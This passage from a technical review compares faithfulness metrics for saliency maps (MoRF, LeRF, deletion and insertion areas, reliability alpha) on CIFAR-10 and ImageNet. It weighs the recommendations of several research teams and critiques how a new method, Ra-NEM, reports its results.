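6. Compare the metrics before discarding any. Correlate their scores across images for each method, and compare their average rankings of the methods. Four methods have only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated metrics would agree completely about 4% of the time.
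7. Report the disagreements. For each metric and replacement value, give the average ranking, the alpha without the baseline, and the share of images on which the best method beats the runner-up.

The main drawback of a low alpha is extra computing time, which the number of images can overstate. For four methods with 100 removals each, MoRF needs about 6,400 runs of the network on its 16 images. F needs 216 images but only about 21,600 runs, because all four methods use the same altered images.

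### When two metrics reverse the ranking

MoRF with the dataset mean has the highest alpha, so a user choosing by alpha alone would pick it. Its interval lies entirely above that of LeRF with random colours, the next highest metric outside the same setting (alpha 0.28, interval 0.26 to 0.30). But the higher alpha means only that MoRF's ranking varies less from image to image. It doesn't show whether MoRF or LeRF is right when their average rankings are roughly opposite.

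The edge detector provides better evidence. It ignores the network, so its good LeRF score is a reason to distrust LeRF here. Tomsett and colleagues use this case to illustrate their advice that developers look for ways to trick a metric. A baseline is therefore useful for testing validity, even though including it can distort alpha.

A user who distrusts LeRF still can't assume that MoRF is right, because the saliency method that scores best on MoRF depends on the replacement colour. The user could also rerun LeRF on the images that the network classifies with less confidence, as Tomsett's team did.

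The CIFAR-10 results support shortlisting gradient times input and SHAP, but not naming either one the best. Reports of this shortlist need the caveat that both methods did worse than random removal in LeRF order.

### Published recommendations

Four papers give advice that bears on this choice.

| Source | Metrics to use | Reliability checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Several | All three, on the user's own model and data | One network, four methods and an edge detector |
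| Gevaert and colleagues | A small set with high alphas and low correlations | Alpha and correlations between metrics, from a pilot study | Eight datasets, 14 methods |
| Fresz and colleagues | More than one where possible | Alpha and inter-method correlation | Two networks, three sets of mosaics |
| *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | At least one for faithfulness and one for stability | None | A review of 105 works |

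Tomsett's team address most of their advice to metric developers. They recommend comparing a new metric with earlier ones for the same property, preferably with numbers, and studying how its variants behave under different conditions. They also want developers to encourage users to find out why the scores vary and how this affects their choice of method. They advise developers of saliency methods to use several metrics and a variety of datasets and models. Their experiment shows only that the problems can occur, but that is reason enough to check for them.

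Gevaert and colleagues give the most detailed instructions for users. The user first picks a baseline, such as random saliency scores or an edge detector. Sometimes the application makes the choice of metrics obvious, as it may when the images have a constant background colour that is a natural replacement value. Otherwise, the user runs a pilot study, trying many metrics on a few images and keeping those with high alphas and low correlations with one another.

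The user next compares every method with the baseline using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the difference between two methods' scores on each image and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The user then compares a few of the best methods in pairs, calculating the share of images on which one beats the other. When the metrics disagreed about Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP on ImageNet, the team suggested that a developer might choose Grad-CAM because it needs much less computation.

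The pilot study can hide the conflicts that the user most needs to know about. On CIFAR-10, the 0.3 cut-off that Gevaert's team used in their pilot would leave only MoRF with the dataset mean, and only after 60 or more removals. It would eliminate F, LeRF and all the versions with random colours, so the user would not see the reversal.

The team prefer a high alpha because it reduces the number of images needed, but a cut-off of 0.3 is much stricter than this requires. With the 256 images per dataset in their main experiments, an alpha of about 0.034 is enough to give the average ranking a reliability of 0.9.

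The two teams also disagree about replacement values. Tomsett's team want developers to analyse the variants, while Gevaert's team recommend choosing a suitable replacement value first, because versions of the same metric usually correlate strongly. But even when two versions correlate, different saliency methods can score best on each, as happened with the two versions of MoRF on CIFAR-10. Gevaert's team found higher correlations for MoRF Deletion on ImageNet, which make this less likely but don't rule it out.

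Their different responses to low alphas are easier to reconcile, because one concerns whole datasets and the other concerns single images. Gevaert's team call for statistical tests before drawing conclusions about a dataset, while Tomsett's team warn against applying dataset averages to a new image.

Fresz and colleagues recommend using several metrics because some methods' maps have an excess of positive importance. They compare this to testing a classifier on unbalanced classes, where a single metric can also mislead. If the placement of negative importance matters, they advise adding specificity or the false-positive rate to one of the other metrics. They also note that a high alpha for one metric doesn't mean that other metrics rank the methods the same way.

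Fresz's team recognise that practitioners need to choose a method without excessive work. The full procedure above may be hard to justify for a small project. Someone with little time could compare two replacement values and two metrics on the leading methods, since more images can't resolve conflicts there.

The July 2026 checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists what a study should report about its saliency maps. Item R8 requires at least one randomisation test, which checks whether scrambling the model's weights or retraining it on shuffled labels changes the maps. Item R9 requires at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. Neither item requires a reliability coefficient, so a study could satisfy both with a metric that ranks methods almost at random from image to image.

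Item R7 comes closest to a reliability check because it calls for random seeds and variance estimates, but it concerns randomness in the saliency method, not in the metric that scores the maps.

The paper's discussion of evaluation recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting their disagreements. This goes further than the checklist, where a single faithfulness metric satisfies R9 and leaves no disagreements to report. One of the paper's examples, a credit risk model, includes a faithfulness score but no stability score.

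*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics, partly on the basis of an overstated account of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The recommendation is still sensible, because a user who computes only one metric can't find out whether others conflict with it.

### What a paper on a new method reports

Møller and colleagues, for example, recently introduced Ra-NEM, a saliency method that trains a second network to predict the saliency map. They measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, on 1,000 ImageNet images and four image classifiers. Ra-NEM had the highest average, 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, an older method that masks random parts of the image.

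The main text reports mean scores and significance tests but no reliability coefficient. One paper is not enough to show what most researchers do.

Møller's team found that Ra-NEM's faithfulness differed from that of every other method with $p < 0.001$ in a paired Wilcoxon test. A p-value this small doesn't show that one method wins consistently. In a sign test, which only counts wins, a method can reach $p < 0.001$ by winning on about 55% of 1,000 images. With two methods, that win rate corresponds to an alpha of about 0.01. Ra-NEM may well win much more often, but readers can't tell without knowing the share of images on which it wins.

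The average also hides a difference between classifiers. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. Møller's team report the VGG16 result, which matters more than the overall average to someone who uses that classifier.

They also varied the replacement value, as Tomsett's team recommend, comparing Ra-NEM, RISE and integrated gradients on one classifier with noise, zeros and blur. The order of the three methods stayed the same, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE fell from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. Ra-NEM was trained with all three kinds of replacement, so its lead is less surprising than it would be for a method trained without them.

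Ra-NEM's training also directly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) takes a similar approach, using a smooth approximation of the pixel ranking so that a network can learn from the deletion and insertion scores. For methods trained this way, a good score on these metrics is partly evidence that the training worked. If the trained method comes first on nearly every image, it can also raise alpha, just as a baseline that nearly always comes last can.

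A metric not used in training would give better evidence. Møller's team also measured how much of the image they had to remove before the predicted class changed. On ResNet50, this share was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. But this metric is closely related to deletion, since it removes pixels in the map's order and replaces them with zeros.

F would be less closely related, but it doesn't suit Ra-NEM, whose scores only rank the pixels. The team therefore left out metrics that assume a linear relation between the scores and changes in the output. They also ran a randomisation test, in which maps from the original and randomised networks had an average rank correlation of only 0.051. This is good evidence that Ra-NEM's maps depend on the network, but a map that depends on the network can still mark the wrong pixels.
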